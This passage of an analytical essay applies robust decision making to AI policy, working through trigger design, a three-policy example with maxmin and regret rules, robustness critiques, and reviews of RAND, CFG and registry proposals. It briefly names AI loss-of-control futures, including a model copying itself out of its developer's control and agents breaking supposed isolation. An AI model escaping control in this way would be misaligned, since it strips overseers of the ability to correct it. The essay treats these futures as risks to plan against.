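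*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends triggers of this kind for AI, such as AI systems completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or doing more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any strategy that assumes slow progress.

A good trigger must catch real danger, avoid false alarms and leave enough time to respond. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, describes this balance as a common difficulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Timing makes this harder. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the response takes a year to prepare, the trigger has to be set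 at an eighth of the dangerous level, when many people will doubt there is a problem. The proposal adds that if everyone involved has reason to keep information secret, the warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act.

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are already triggers of this kind. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the companies for setting them but finds that the triggers are internal to each company and treat each hazard separately. For example, none covers a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. A trigger is also a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it as its models approach the threshold, as Anthropic did with its trigger for automated AI research.

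### Three policies in three futures

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule for choosing a policy. A government can let AI development proceed, require a new licence at each stage of capability, or pause development. The future may be benign, bring heavy misuse of AI, or bring a loss of control over it. The table gives the loss from each policy in each future, on a scale where higher is worse:

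| Policy | Benign (90%) | Heavy misuse (7%) | Loss of control (3%) | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 60 | 100 | 7.2 | 100 | 80 |
| Staged licensing | 15 | 25 | 50 | 16.75 | 50 | 30 |
| Pause | 40 | 30 | 20 | 38.7 | 40 | 40 |

Proceeding has the lowest expected loss. A government that considers only the worst case (the maxmin rule) would choose a pause. A government that minimizes its largest possible regret (the minimax regret rule) would choose licensing. The largest regret for licensing is 30, because its loss if control is lost is 50, compared with 20 for a pause.

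An RDM analyst would also ask how far the probabilities would have to move to change which policy is best. Suppose the ratio of heavy misuse to loss of control stays at 7 to 3. Proceeding then has the lowest expected loss if the combined probability of the two bad futures is below about 28%, licensing does between about 28% and 82%, and a pause does above that. Two advisers who put the combined probability at 1% and 20% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would recommend proceeding. Advisers at 20% and 35% are much closer in relative terms, but they do need to settle theirs because the first would recommend proceeding and the second licensing.

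Regret has an awkward property, which is that adding a policy nobody wants can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI, with losses of 70, 40 and 0. The best possible result after a loss of control is now 0 instead of 20, so the other policies' regrets in that future all rise by 20:

| Policy | Largest regret without the ban | Largest regret with the ban |
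|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 80 | 100 |
| Staged licensing | 30 | 50 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | – | 70 |

The rule now selects a pause instead of licensing. The ban comes third, so the government wouldn't adopt it, but a campaigner who wanted a pause could get one by proposing a ban. This tactic doesn't work with expected loss or worst loss, because both score each policy separately before ranking them.

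### Does robustness bring probabilities back?

People who use RDM often recommend satisficing, which means looking for a good enough result instead of the best one. A robust policy is then one that is good enough in as many futures as possible. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether "as many as possible" brings back the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

Counting the futures in which a policy performs acceptably gives each future on the list equal weight, which has the same effect as calling them equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that operations researchers who proposed a similar measure of robustness in 1972 acknowledged this. The result therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. Suppose a policy passes in any of the three futures where its loss is 30 or less. Licensing passes in the benign future and under heavy misuse, while a pause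 passes under heavy misuse and after a loss of control, so each passes in two futures out of three. If the analyst divides the benign future into one with fast growth and one with slow growth, and the losses stay the same, licensing passes in three out of four and a pause in two. If the analyst instead divides loss of control into sudden and gradual versions, again with the same losses, a pause passes in three out of four and licensing in two.

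An analyst can instead compare policies by the share of the probability range over which each is acceptable. Suppose the evidence allows any combined probability from 0 to 60% for the two bad futures, and an expected loss of up to 30 is acceptable. Licensing is acceptable across the whole range, proceeding is acceptable up to about 42%, and a pause is never acceptable. Licensing is clearly the most robust. The robustness of proceeding depends on the scale, because it is acceptable over about 70% of the range if each percentage point counts equally, but about 94% on a logarithmic scale that starts at 0.1%.

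Leonard Savage objected to weighting probabilities in this way. If a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 30%, for that person the risk is 12%, the average of the three. Anyone who puts probabilities on probabilities therefore ends up with one number and could simply use expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Savage's argument rests on the assumption that exactly one of the probabilities is correct and nobody knows which. Some philosophers think that vague evidence doesn't support any single probability, so the right response is to adopt the whole set. On this view, the weight on part of the set is more like the share of a committee that supports a proposal. It isn't the chance that the truth lies in that part, just as the share isn't the probability that the committee is right.

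They are unsure how many people this will persuade, and there are two good reasons for doubt. Researchers who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also doesn't help when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. The charge therefore seems right for most RDM studies. It matters little for a study that describes where policies fail and leaves the weighing to decision makers, but it is serious for one that ranks policies by the number of futures they survive.

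### Why settle for good enough?

They also ask why anyone should look for a policy that is acceptable in many futures instead of one that is the best in many futures. The economist Herbert Simon, who popularized satisficing, had a practical reason. Searching takes effort, so people sensibly stop at the first option that meets their needs. That may justify running 1,611 futures instead of millions, but it can't justify the rule for choosing a policy, because by then all the options are available to compare.

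Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better reason from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution that the evidence allows as a voter. If each votes only for its favourite policy, similar policies split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If the combination is offered in two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter supports every policy it finds acceptable, so most of the 60% would support both versions. This matters for policy analysis because any policy can be divided into endless variants.

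The argument works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. Most RDM studies define it by regret, which depends on the other policies available, so adding a permanent ban to the options can change which policies count as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. If any loss up to 40 is acceptable, a pause is acceptable in all three futures, licensing in two and proceeding in one, whether or not a ban is among the options.

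RDM's developers defended using regret to compare strategies because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this is the wrong standard for catastrophes. If runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be catastrophic.

This is a strong argument for a fixed threshold, but someone has to choose it. In the example, a limit of 25 favours licensing, 40 favours a pause, and 50 leaves the two tied. A threshold also ignores how badly a policy fails, so with a limit of 50, a loss of 51 counts the same as human extinction. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that a voting method without a threshold might be better still. They also see satisficing as a way to narrow the list before decision makers reject any policy that does worse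 than another in every future.

### Who chooses the futures?

Even with a fixed threshold, the analyst still chooses which futures to consider. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth, in which a less careful country takes the lead in AI, with losses of 30 for proceeding, 45 for licensing and 90 for a pause. Licensing is now the best option under the worst-case rule, because a pause could lead to a loss of 90. An expected-value calculation would give the new future little weight if it was unlikely, but the worst-case rule gives every listed future full weight, however unlikely it is.

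This matters less if people trust the simulation. A water company can test a reservoir against decades of rainfall records and well-understood equations, so others would soon notice if an analyst left out droughts. Nobody has comparable records of how much a licensing law reduces the chance of losing control of AI. If the modeller assumes that licences work well, licensing will do well in nearly all the simulated futures. Running 10,000 futures instead of 100 wouldn't help, because a mistake in that assumption would affect them all.

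Defenders can answer that the method doesn't need an accurate simulation. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains a distinction drawn by Steven Bankes, whose work RDM builds on. Some modellers combine established knowledge into one model that stands in for the real system. Others accept that many models are plausible and run all of them to see how the conclusions change. Modellers using the second approach learn when a strategy fails from the whole collection of runs, so no single run has to be accurate.

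That answer is good when the aim is to find weaknesses. A crude simulation in which supposedly isolated AI agents could sometimes communicate would have shown how much a safety plan depended on their isolation, even if every number in the simulation was wrong. But the answer is poor when someone wants to show that a policy is safe, because a policy that survives every simulated future may still fail against dangers the modellers didn't think of.

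One remedy is to let a policy's opponents add their own possible futures and models to the analysis. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants robust solutions to come from deliberation that combines several models, and hopes this will repair debate between experts, decision makers and the public. Opponents who contributed futures might at least find it harder to dismiss the results.

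### Completed work on AI

The most prominent official study to take this approach is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security after Congress required it in a 2022 law. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives rates where possible. For example, an asteroid about three kilometres across strikes roughly once in 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. The study gives no figure for AI and calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

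They had two reasons for not building the study around probabilities. First, evidence on several of the hazards is sparse, and they doubted that even structured expert panels could make up for that. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that they thought ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. The first reason applies well to AI. The second is less convincing, because a government that divides one budget among six hazards has to compare them somehow.

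Avoiding numbers didn't remove the ambiguity either. A summary table in the assessment lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but the text says the uncertainties make it hard to determine the change with any confidence.

Willis and colleagues recommend testing combinations of policies against many plausible scenarios, adjusting them as information arrives, and preferring robust strategies to optimal ones. They didn't run such a test for AI because their task was to assess risks, not manage them. Their list of ways to reduce each risk marks response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That seems wrong, since uncertainty about the pathway is a reason to prepare for consequences that many pathways share. They themselves note elsewhere that civil defence and a more resilient society would help with many, possibly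 all, of the hazards.

A think tank in Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has gone further and compared specific policies. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, written after the main AI companies signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, uses five futures for Europe:

- AI progress slows down.
- A few companies dominate.
- The United States and China race each other.
- A serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation.
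- AI systems automate their own improvement.

Evaluators rated more than 40 policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also said how confident they were in each policy and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept the 20 that did well across all the futures, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular futures. Evaluators rated six of the 20 very urgent, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and research on making models harder to misuse.

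These results are expert opinions, not the output of a simulation. They can't show at what speed of progress or number of attacks a policy would start to fail, and finding that out is the main purpose of an RDM study. The test also left out an important kind of future, in which governments adopt only some of the policies. CFG itself warns against this because missing parts would undermine the whole package. If each of the 20 policies independently had a 90% chance of adoption, the chance that all of them would be adopted would be about 12%. CFG also rates the political feasibility of a unified capital market, one of the most urgent policies, as low.

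*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) also uses parts of the approach. It sets out six possible American strategies and several "no-regret" steps that could form the basis of a comprehensive one. Strictly, a no-regret step must be at least as good as every alternative in every future, and none of the three policies in the invented example meets that standard. People often use the phrase more loosely, for steps worth taking whatever happens.

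Girven describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which experienced policymakers face two crises at once. China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company says it has already built it. Across six runs, participants struggled, and the same needs kept coming up, such as a credible way to check technical claims and the ability to act quickly. Such an exercise can expose gaps that any simulation would miss, because real people improvise. But it tests only one scenario, even over several runs, while RDM can be used to test thousands.

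### Proposals

Nobody seems to have published a full RDM study of AI policy, with a simulation, many futures and a search for failures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reports no known examples of this kind of computer modelling for AI governance, and proposes building an open model that think tanks could adapt. It acknowledges that sharing a model could make the think tanks' mistakes more alike. AI companies might also use the model to predict what the think tanks will do.

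Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans instead. An independent panel would write scenarios. Each AI company, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

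The argument for the registry draws on experiments in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to people investing less when they can't tell what others will do. A registry could reduce that doubt without agreement on probabilities. But companies have reasons to resist it, since a published plan exposes their trade-offs and limits their freedom to respond to competitors. Mengesha recognises this and suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

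The 2025 paper *Dark Speculation* takes a different route and tries to produce probabilities after all. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process, so that events move from the unimagined to the imagined before they happen. The paper models total losses over a period of t years as:

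X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen once in 50 years on average and cost $200 billion each, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and an analyst who relied only on those ten years would put the expected loss at zero. The paper's model shows that, under certain assumptions, adding imagined events gives better estimates than history alone. For AI, history alone is easy to improve on, because it contains no catastrophe on the scale people fear.

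The scheme's main precedent supports having insurers estimate the cost of a catastrophe, but not its probability. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. They can estimate the cost because they know which buildings and workers they cover there, but the request quoted in the paper doesn't require an estimate of how likely the attack is. Underwriters in the AI scheme would have to estimate the likelihood too, and they have no record of claims to start from.

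The paper also recommends rich, detailed stories, partly to restrain fears about implausible events. They could have the opposite effect, since in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, extra detail made an event seem more likely to forecasters. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent, as the paper advises, would stop the writers from defending their stories, but the underwriters would still have to read them. A trial could test whether the detail inflates probability estimates by giving some underwriters the full story and others a one-line summary of the same event.
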